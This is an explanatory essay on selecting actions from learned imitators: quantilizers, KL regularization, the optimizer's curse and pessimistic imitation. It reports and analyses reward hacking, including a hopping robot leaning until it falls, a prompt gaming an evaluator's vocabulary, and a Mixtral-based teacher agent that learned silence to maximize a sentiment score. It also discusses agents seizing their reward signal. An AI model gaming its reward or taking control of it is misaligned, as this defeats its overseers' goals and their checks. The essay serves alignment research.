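# Penalizing uncertainty when selecting actions from a learned imitator

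## What goes wrong when high-scoring actions are picked from a learned imitator?

Imitation learning builds an AI system by training a model to predict what a demonstrator would do. The demonstrator is a person or another trusted source of behaviour, and the trained model is called the imitator. In each situation, the imitator estimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each available action. The demonstrations might be recordings of somebody steering a robot arm or, for a language model, text that people wrote. Sampling from a good imitator gives behaviour about as competent and as safe as the demonstrator's.

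Developers usually want something more competent than that, so they add a utility function, which scores how well each action should serve some goal, and use it to choose among the imitator's proposed actions. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a robot policy that was fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations and then kept fixed. At each decision, a small model that predicts success scored two candidate movements drawn from the policy, and the robot executed the better one. Average success rose from 78.8% to 82.3% on four simulated tasks, and from 44.7% to 67.3% on three tasks with a physical robot.

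The system keeps the imitator because scores are wrong for some actions, and searching every possible action for the highest score tends to find those actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained one agent to maximize the forward lean of a simulated hopping robot, as a proxy for moving forward, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The same problem occurs with language models. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a prompt change raised an evaluator's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the evaluator's preferred vocabulary, while precision at finding actual defects did not change. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, statistically, a score that predicts well on ordinary outputs is not guaranteed to predict well on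 the unusual outputs that optimization finds.

Choosing only from actions a person might take guards against such errors, because people rarely take disastrous actions, however high their faulty scores are. The selector chooses from a distribution called the base distribution, which here comes from the imitator.

### The quantilizer and its bound

The quantilizer is the cleanest version of this idea. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. To define it, let $D(a)$ be the base distribution's probability for action $a$, let $U(a)$ be the action's utility score, and fix a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1.

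1. Sort the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up base probability, until the total reaches $q$.
3. Discard everything below that point, and sample from what remains in proportion to base probability.

Each action above the cutoff gets probability $D(a)/q$. The action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, and everything below it gets zero. Suppose there are three actions with base probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, in descending order of score, and $q$ is 0.1. The highest-scoring action gets 0.05/0.1, or one half. The second gets the other half, since only 0.05 of its 0.10 falls within the top 0.1. The third gets zero, even though it is the most likely under the base distribution. With $q = 1$ the quantilizer is plain imitation, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches picking the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability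 under the base distribution.

The guarantee follows in two lines. By construction, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be some harm that the utility function leaves out. Multiply both sides by $c(a)$ and add up over all actions:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm of using the quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. This bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is. If the base distribution rarely does a given kind of harm, the quantilizer can increase that harm by at most the same factor.

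Taylor also proved that no other selector achieves a higher expected score under the same bound on expected cost. If a strategy raises the probability of some action by more than a factor of $1/q$, the bound can fail when all the harm comes from that action. Carey points out that many familiar ways of mixing imitation with optimization have this problem. With a continuous range of actions, a method that picks the single best compromise puts all of its probability on an action the base distribution almost never produces, so its possible loss has no limit.

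Even with a perfect base distribution, the bound requires the hidden term to measure only harm. If ordinary human actions also have large unscored benefits, the quantilizer may lose them, and Carey shows that when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. Repetition also weakens the bound, as MIRI notes, because choosing each of ten successive actions with a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular ten-step sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

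The experimental evidence is limited and mixed. Carey built quantilizers by training imitators on only the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, then tested them on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In all three tasks, the pure optimizers gamed the score and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly outperformed plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only in the pinball game.

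### Which distribution the bound is about

In the derivation, $D$ is whatever distribution the selector actually uses, and it need not describe human behavior. In Taylor's motivating case, $D$ weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, but no developer has that distribution. Developers have samples from it, as Carey warns, and a model fitted to those samples.

Suppose the utility function mistakenly ranks a harmful action X above all others, and let $q = 0.001$. A human in this situation would take X with probability $10^{-9}$, but the imitator assigns it probability $10^{-4}$.

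- If the selector had the true human distribution, X's share of the selection would be at most $10^{-9}/10^{-3}$, or one in a million.
- With the imitator, its share is $10^{-4}/10^{-3}$, or 10%.

X is an overestimated action, meaning the imitator gives it far more probability than the human demonstrator does, here 100,000 times as much. The quantilizer then multiplies that probability by another 1,000. Suppose that X does a million units of damage and every other action does none. The human causes an expected 0.001 units per decision, so someone who read the guarantee as a bound relative to the human would expect at most 1 unit from the quantilizer. It actually causes an expected 100,000. The theorem still holds, since sampling from the imitator directly would cause an expected 100 units per decision and the quantilizer causes exactly 1,000 times that.

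In general, if the imitator overestimates an action's probability by a factor $r(a)$, the best guarantee is that the system takes it with at most $r(a)/q$ times the human probability. Knowing the imitator's average error across actions helps little, because the selector keeps the high-scoring actions and so concentrates any excess probability the imitator has placed on them. Stricter selection makes this worse. At $q = 0.0001$, X fills the whole selection and the system always takes it, whereas with the true human probabilities it would take X only once in 100,000 times.

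The same calculation applies to other selectors. Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ candidates from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. As Wahi notes, its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. In 1,000 draws, X appears, and therefore wins, about 9.5% of the time if the draws come from the imitator, but only one time in a million if they come from the human distribution. Choosing among only a few candidates is much less risky. A robot that compares two candidates, as in the experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, can at most double the probability of any movement, so it would take an action like X at most once in 5,000 decisions.

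### KL regularization and the direction of the error

The other common way to stay near a base distribution is a penalty during training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)$ measures how far a distribution $P$ departs from a reference $R$. It is the average of $\log\big(P(a)/R(a)\big)$ over actions drawn from $P$. It is zero when the two are the same and large when $P$ often takes actions that $R$ makes very unlikely. KL regularization trains a policy $\pi$, the rule by which the system picks actions, to maximize its expected score minus $\beta$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual reason, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026)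 treats the penalized objective as standard, but notes that some recent methods drop the penalty to allow larger changes, while other work defends it for performance and stability.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Matrenok and colleagues state as

$$\pi^*(a) \propto D(a)\,\exp\big(U(a)/\beta\big).$$

So the score multiplies base probabilities here too, but the multiplier grows with the score advantage and has no fixed ceiling like $1/q$. Suppose all other actions have the same score and X's score is $6.9\beta$ higher, which makes the multiplier about 1,000. X's probability under the policy is then about 9% if $D$ is the imitator, and about one in a million if $D$ is the human distribution.

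Good imitation training does not rule out such cases, because the KL divergence it keeps small runs in the other direction. The standard method adjusts the model to give high probability to the actions in the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury et al., 2019) shows that this amounts to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$, which is an average over actions the demonstrator takes. It heavily penalizes an imitator that gives little probability to an action the demonstrator takes, but has no explicit penalty for outlier actions that the demonstrator avoids. In the paper's illustration, expert drivers pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and an imitator restricted to a single bell curve covers both routes by putting most of its probability in the middle, where the obstacle is.

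Training only weakly discourages the imitator from overestimating the probability of action X. Raising that probability from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-4}$ adds only about 0.0001 to the divergence (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms), because it takes so little probability from other actions. Underestimating by the same factor can add far more. If the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time and the imitator gives it a probability of one in ten million, the divergence grows by about 0.1, a thousand times as much. An imitator can therefore have an excellent training loss and still be wrong by five orders of magnitude about the probability of an action that a selector will find.

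Training keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, and regularization keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. A safety argument needs a small $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$, which does not follow from the other two. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a small example. In it, the demonstrator never takes a certain action, the imitator takes it with a very small probability, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. The training divergence is then tiny and the regularization divergence is zero, but the divergence from policy to demonstrator is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action the demonstrator never takes. The paper also shows that the problem remains when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor.

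### Two things a small probability can mean

An imitator can assign an action a probability of one in ten thousand for two different reasons. The demonstrator may really take the action once in ten thousand times, through whim, slips or changes of mood. This is randomness in the demonstrator's own behaviour, and more data would only confirm the number. Alternatively, the demonstrator may either always or never take the action in this situation, and the imitator, without enough data to tell which, gives "always" a probability of one in ten thousand. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge, and more demonstrations of the right kind would remove it.

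A selector that sees only the imitator's probability for an action cannot tell whether it reflects real randomness in the demonstrator's behavior or the imitator's uncertainty about that behavior, so it may pick the action in either case. If it reflects real randomness, the imitator's probability matches the demonstrator's, and the quantilizer's bound holds relative to the demonstrator too. If it reflects uncertainty, the demonstrator very probably never takes the action. Cohen and colleagues argue that this second case must be common in unfamiliar situations, because a careful imitator has to leave some probability on many actions that the demonstrator would never take. Deployed systems already struggle in such situations. *VLS* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, reports that imitation-trained policies are severely brittle when backgrounds, object layouts or instructions differ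 from the demonstrations.

The distinction matters for fixing the problem because epistemic uncertainty can show up as disagreement between models. Several models that fit the same demonstrations will tend to agree about a real one-in-ten-thousand habit and disagree about an action the demonstrations don't cover. But disagreement doesn't reveal every error. The imitator that steers into the obstacle fails because a bell curve cannot represent two separate routes, and a dozen models with the same limitation would agree on the same wrong answer.

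The corrections below all work at the moment of selection, by adjusting the probabilities or scores that the selector uses.

- The posterior mean averages the probabilities from all candidate imitators, weighting each candidate by how credible it is given the data.
- The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability found in the top set, meaning the candidates with enough posterior weight to take seriously, and leaves the missing probability to abstention, which is choosing no action or asking the demonstrator.
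- A lower confidence bound is a deliberately low estimate of an action's probability, computed from an ensemble of imitators trained on the same task with different starting points, data samples or designs.
- A disagreement discount reduces an action's score or probability according to how much the members of the ensemble differ about it.
- Selection from the overlap uses only the probability mass on which several separately built models agree, found by summing the lowest probability that each action receives.

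## Does a correct Bayesian estimate already remove the error?

Decision analysts have a standard remedy for a version of this problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the estimate for the recommended option will be too high on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive.

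### The curse and its remedy

In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With ten options the gap is 1.54, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty. The gap is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the paper reported a gap of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected to 0.54.

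*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate and at most as high a true value, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is best does not depend on the estimates. The chosen option's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

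An imitator's probabilities are estimates too. Suppose a thousand actions score higher than all others, and people take each of them once in a million decisions. A noisy imitator assigns a probability of $10^{-4}$ to ten of them, chosen at random, and zero to the other 990. The estimate for each action is unbiased, since a 1% chance of $10^{-4}$ averages out to $10^{-6}$. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ selects only from those ten actions, whose probabilities the imitator overestimates a hundredfold. A safety bound is a forecast of how decisions will turn out, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse makes such forecasts too optimistic even when it doesn't lead to bad decisions.

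Smith and Winkler propose ranking the options by posterior mean instead of by raw estimate. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over the true values, describes how noisy the estimates are, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the two. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) retells an example about drug compounds whose true effects vary with a variance of 1 and whose measurements add noise with a variance of 4. The posterior mean is one fifth of the measurement, so a compound that measured 5 gets an estimate of 1, whether or not its measurement was the highest in the batch.

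A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* raised a natural objection: the adjusted numbers are just another batch of estimates, so picking the highest should bring the curse back. It doesn't, and the reason takes one line. Let $x$ be all the data, $v_i$ the true value of option $i$, and $m_i(x) = \mathbb{E}[v_i \mid x]$ its posterior mean. The selector picks some option $i^*(x)$ by looking at the data. Once $x$ is known, $i^*(x)$ is simply a particular option, so

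$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_{i^*(x)} \,\big|\, x\big] = m_{i^*(x)}(x).$$

The expected error is zero for every data set, so it is also zero on average, whatever rule the selector uses. This is because the posterior means are unbiased given the data, which the analyst has when choosing, while the original estimates were unbiased given the true values, which the analyst never sees.

The same line covers imitators if $v_i$ stands for the demonstrator's probability of taking an action. The posterior mean is

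$$\bar p(a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(a),$$

where $\nu$ runs over the candidate imitators and $w(\nu)$ is the credence each deserves given the demonstrations. In the example of the thousand actions, somebody who knew that the imitator had placed its $10^{-4}$s at random would give every action $10^{-6}$, and the quantilizer would behave exactly as if it had the human distribution.

This immunity depends on two conditions. First, the posterior must use all the data that the selector uses, as *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) explains. Here that includes the utility scores. If an extremely high score is a sign that something is wrong with an action, it is also evidence about whether people take that action. Second, the prior must be right. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports the statistician Philip Dawid's view that when selection seems to spoil a Bayesian answer,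 the fault lies in a poor prior, not in the updating. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get these distributions. The discussion below assumes for now that the imitator has a perfect prior and updates perfectly.

### Calibrated and still exploitable

Suppose again that the utility function ranks a harmful action X first, and that 99% of the posterior weight is on candidate imitators under which people never take X in this situation, while 1% is on candidates under which they take it with probability 0.01. The posterior mean probability of X is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}$. With $q = 0.001$, X is selected with probability 10%, the same as when the imitator was wrong.

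The imitator's estimate is still correct. Suppose there are 10,000 unfamiliar situations, each with its own version of X and the same posterior. In 9,900 of them people never take the action, and in the other 100 they take it 1% of the time. A person facing each situation once would take the action about once in total, which matches the imitator's probability of $10^{-4}$ per situation. The quantilizer takes it about 1,000 times, and about 990 of those are in situations where no person ever would. If the quantilizer had known the human probabilities in each situation, it would have taken the action in all 100 situations where people sometimes do and in no others.

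The posterior mean therefore removes the errors that come from noise but leaves those that come from genuine uncertainty. Bayesian decision theory recommends this same average. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that a risk-neutral decision maker can use the average over the posterior exactly as they would use the true distribution if they knew it. This result assumes that the decision maker knows the loss from each outcome. The quantilizer's utility function omits some of that loss, so a correct estimate can still mislead the decision.

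### Where the guarantee is lost

The size of the loss can be derived exactly. Let $p(a)$ be the demonstrator's true probability of taking action $a$ and $c(a)$, as before, the hidden harm. Both are uncertain, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that uncertainty, given all the data. Trusting the demonstrator means believing that people do little harm when they act for themselves, so that

$$H = \sum_a \mathbb{E}\big[p(a)\,c(a)\big]$$

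is small. This is an expected product. It can be tiny even if many actions would be terrible, provided that people avoid the terrible ones.

The quantilizer doesn't have $p(a)$. It has $\bar p(a) = \mathbb{E}[p(a)]$, and it takes each action with probability at most $\bar p(a)/q$. That number is fixed by the data, so it cannot rise and fall with the unknown harm. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most

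$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \mathbb{E}[p(a)]\,\mathbb{E}[c(a)] \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\Big(H - \sum_a \mathrm{Cov}\big(p(a), c(a)\big)\Big).$$

The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is negative because people avoid an action when it is harmful, so subtracting it makes the bound larger.

Suppose X does a million units of damage in the cases where people never take it, and none in the cases where they sometimes do. Then $H$ is zero, since nobody takes X when it is harmful. But the average probability is $10^{-4}$ and the average harm is 990,000 units, so their product is 99. Dividing by $q$ gives 99,000 units per decision. Someone who applied the quantilizer's guarantee to the human demonstrator would have expected no harm.

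If people took X just as often on average but without regard to harm, the covariance would be zero. $H$ would be 99, and a bound of 99,000 would accurately describe a quantilizer built on a careless demonstrator. People are worth imitating because their choices respond to harms the utility function misses, and averaging over the posterior discards that response. When the uncertainty concerns something harmless, such as which hand people use to open a door, the covariance is zero and the posterior mean loses nothing.

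A system that could estimate $\mathbb{E}[c(a)]$ would reject X, but $c$ is by definition what nobody managed to write down. Handing the decision to the demonstrator also works, because the demonstrator acts on the real $p(a)$ and so does only $H$ in expected harm. More data helps too, but the system would have to become nearly certain that people never take X. If its credence that people sometimes take X is $w$, the expected harm in this example is about $10^7 w$ units, and keeping it below one unit requires $w$ below one in ten million. Such certainty is hard to reach about a single action in a situation that the demonstrations never covered.

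### How much doubt an ideal imitator keeps

Cohen and colleagues worked out how much doubt would remain in the best imitator that theory can describe. Their counterexample showing that KL divergence obeys no triangle inequality used a very simple imitator, but their main theorem covers one built on Solomonoff induction (Solomonoff, 1964). This is Bayesian prediction over every predictor that a computer program can express. A predictor whose program is $\ell$ bits long gets prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler predictors start out more credible.

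The theorem concerns a moment when something happens for the first time. Let $E$ be that event, $U$ the utility function, $\xi$ the Solomonoff imitator, $h$ the history so far, and $v$ any value short of the best achievable. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes a thing. Then some policy $\pi$ achieves more than $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big),$$

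measured in bits over the whole rest of the agent's life. (The printed theorem divides the right side by log 2, but its proof gives this form.) The constant $d$ covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The last term is harder to interpret, but $v$ can be chosen to keep it small, possibly at some cost in how close $v$ comes to the optimum. The demonstrator's behaviour appears nowhere on the right-hand side, and neither does the amount of training data.

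The proof works by giving every candidate a twin.

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and from then on predicts a near-optimal pursuit of $U$.
2. The twin needs only a fixed number of extra bits, $\Delta$, to describe $E$, $U$ and the switch. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
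3. As long as $E$ has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no demonstration could have favoured one over the other. The ratio of their weights is still at least $2^{-\Delta}$.
4. Adding up over all candidates, the twins hold at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the posterior when $E$ occurs. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it, which limits the divergence to $\Delta$ bits.

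The switch lowers the behaviour's probability only once, however long the behaviour goes on. After a few actions that fit the twins, the imitator treats those actions as evidence that the demonstrator really has switched, and further actions of the same kind become likely. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the twins would start with about a billionth of the posterior, and the negative log-probability of the whole switch would be about 21 nats. A 0.001-quantilizer that selects afresh at each step can multiply the probability of a three-step sequence by $10^9$, so three steps could make the switch likely.

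Cohen and colleagues assume that near-optimal behaviour is harmful, which the theorem does not establish. Their example is an agent that can keep its reward near the maximum forever only by taking control of the reward signal.

An agent can also wait, imitating faithfully and using none of its KL allowance, until something simple and unprecedented happens. More experience does not readily exhaust such events. The paper's Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses time steps as the events. "It is now step $T$" is unprecedented when it first becomes true, and however late it is, some later $T$ has a very short description, such as a tower of powers of ten. The proposition is limited because the next such $T$ may lie far beyond the life of any real agent. For practical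 purposes, the paper's comparison with self-driving cars is more convincing. Even with enormous data sets, developers keep running into road conditions that their cars have never seen.

The paper also considers total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, but switching to this measure doesn't help. Under a limit on total variation distance, the policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed utility function, even if the imitator is perfect. A limit of 0.01 lets the policy move one percentage point of probability onto something no human would do. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the base distribution gives probability zero, but an open-minded Bayesian imitator gives almost nothing probability zero.

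### A language model playing teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, the open-weight Mixtral-8x7B. They used the base version, which was trained only to predict text. The model wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens (word fragments). The base distribution was Mixtral's own predictions of the teacher's lines.

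The usual fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Once an agent found a strategy with high reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and penalties large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore show what successful optimization does within that budget, but not how reliably training succeeds.

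With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing in return, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early to establish this pattern, after which staying silent used very little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewarded replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used nearly all of it to move toward the same behavior, with moderate success.

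The researchers then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat budget. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow a complete change of behaviour.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first transcript in each pair won, with 95% margins of error of at most about five percentage points.

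| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues connect this to overestimated actions by noting that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so a policy that always did something the base model does in one episode out of 22,000 would use up a budget of 10 nats. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents are further from real teachers than from the model of real teachers, which is the gap that the theory predicts. But this is a judgement about the training data, made without counting such conversations.

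The paper acknowledges that its experiment leaves part of the argument untested. The theorem depends on near-optimal policies being simple because they are optimal. Silence is probably optimal here, and it is simple, but its simplicity doesn't come from being optimal for a sentiment score. The paper also says that both the base model and the training were too weak to validate the theory directly.

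Mixtral is a single set of weights with no posterior to inspect, so the experiment also can't show that uncertainty about the teacher made it assign silence such a high probability. A language model that had only learned to continue repeated patterns would give the same result. The experiment does show that a selector can find a simple, unhelpful behaviour to which a widely used type of imitator assigns too much probability, and can do so while departing from the imitator by an amount that looks small.

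### Trained networks and the Bayesian ideal

One objection to the theorem is that nobody imitates people with Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed. Neural networks learn by adjusting weights, not by considering every possible program. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction formally describes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

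There is some evidence that networks share the preference of Solomonoff's prior for simplicity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) collects several results, including a proof that in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the ordinary practice of keeping weights small already favours algorithmically simple functions very strongly. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) interprets language-model training as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior that never gives a sequence more weight than the prior does. But that upper bound doesn't carry the theorem over to networks, because the proof needs a lower bound on the weight of the twins.

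Others reject the comparison, as in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) questions whether the theory is a sensible ideal for machine learning, drawing on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%. A program can generate that sequence, but the predictor never learns it. No real network can therefore have the universality that Solomonoff wanted.

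However, the twin argument requires much less than universality. It requires an imitator that can represent "behave as before until something new happens, then behave differently", that doesn't assign such a switch an extremely low probability, and that has no data on what follows the new event. Language models plausibly meet the first requirement, since ordinary text is full of people who change their behaviour when circumstances change. The theorem can't establish how much probability a network assigns to a given switch. As *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* notes, program lengths depend on the choice of programming language, so the constant $d$ could correspond to 20 nats in one system and 2,000 in another. The probability has to be measured, and the Mixtral agents provide a single data point for only one behaviour.

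*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a follow-up paper, uses the same leftover doubt for the opposite purpose. Its agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a reward of $-L$ possible. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out that $-L$ will follow forever, so its expected reward drops and it hands control to a trusted mentor. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the complexity of an event $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. The penalty has to be exponentially large in the event's complexity because the doubt it multiplies is exponentially small. This agent isn't computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones.

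If trained networks are far from the Bayesian ideal, the theorem may not apply to them, but the proof that posterior means are immune to the optimizer's curse doesn't apply either. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* warns that acting on a single fitted model discards epistemic uncertainty and can lead to disappointing results on new data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data, yet whose forecast for the decision it recommends can be too high by any amount. The model's errors are in regions where data are sparse, and the optimization selects decisions from those regions. Ensembles can approximate a posterior, but the approximation has to be good for those rare actions.

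An imitator far from the Bayesian ideal can suffer from ordinary overestimation, and one close to it still has some uncertainty that a selector can exploit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers who want a base distribution for a goal-directed agent should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation. Instead of averaging over the credible models of human behavior, they would give each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. If people never take action X under 99% of the posterior, the 1% under which they sometimes do would then no longer be enough to give X a positive probability.

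## How does taking the lowest plausible probability protect the selection?

The rule of using the lowest credible probability comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator in that paper acts by itself when the credible models of the demonstrator agree. When they disagree, it hands the decision to the demonstrator and learns from what the demonstrator does, so it keeps learning while it works. Earlier theory of imitation learning covered only tasks that restart, such as driving with a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted guarantees for tasks that don't restart, such as driving with only one car.

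### How the imitator decides

The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of candidate models. Each candidate $\nu$ has a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to one. Each candidate also gives every action a probability based on everything that has happened so far.

1. It computes each candidate's posterior weight $w(\nu)$, which is proportional to the prior weight times the probabilities that the candidate gave to the actions the demonstrator actually chose. Actions that the imitator chose don't count.
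2. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and forms the top set $T$. A candidate belongs to $T$ if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

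Writing $\nu_n$ for the candidate ranked $n$th, the rules are

$$\nu_n \in T \iff w(\nu_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\nu_m), \qquad \underline{p}(a) = \min_{\nu \in T} \nu(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \underline{p}(a).$$

Here $\underline{p}$ is the pessimistic imitator and $\theta$ is the probability of asking. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the rule as a refusal to act under Knightian uncertainty, which is ignorance about situations the system has learned no model for.

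Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and three possible actions: left, right and the harmful action X.

| | Posterior weight | Left | Right | X | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Candidate B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Candidate C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Posterior mean | | 0.59 | 0.408 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Minimum with $\alpha = 0.05$ (A and B) | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
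| Minimum with $\alpha = 0.005$ (all three) | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

A smaller $\alpha$ lets more candidates into the top set. An extra candidate can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the system becomes more cautious and asks more often. The top set includes every candidate whose posterior weight is at least $\alpha$. It never has more than $1/\alpha$ members, because the $n$th-ranked candidate has at most $1/n$ of the combined weight of the first $n$.

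### Why the estimate cannot be too high

Let $p(a)$ be the demonstrator's true probability of taking action $a$. If the true demonstrator is one of the candidates in the top set, then $p(a)$ is one of the numbers from which the imitator takes the minimum. So

$$\underline{p}(a) \le p(a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The proof assumes nothing about the other candidates and holds however unfamiliar the situation is. Because the system takes the lowest probability, a false candidate in the top set can lower an action's probability but never raise it. This protects against the twin programs that make ideal Bayesian imitation fail, because a twin that departs from the demonstrator can only make the system ask for help.

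In the earlier example of 10,000 unfamiliar situations, 99% of the posterior weight is on candidates under which people never take X. If even one of those candidates is in the top set, X gets probability zero. A 0.001-quantilizer that used the posterior mean took X about 1,000 times, and one that uses the minimum never takes it. It also never takes X in the 100 situations where people sometimes do, so the system misses some legitimate actions.

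The inequality can fail if the true demonstrator is outside the top set. For example, if C in the table is the true demonstrator and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the system goes right by its own choice with probability 0.4, but the demonstrator would go right with probability only 0.3.

Theorem 2 of the paper limits how likely this is. If $w_0$ is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, then

$$P(\text{the true demonstrator is in } T \text{ at every step}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w_0}.$$

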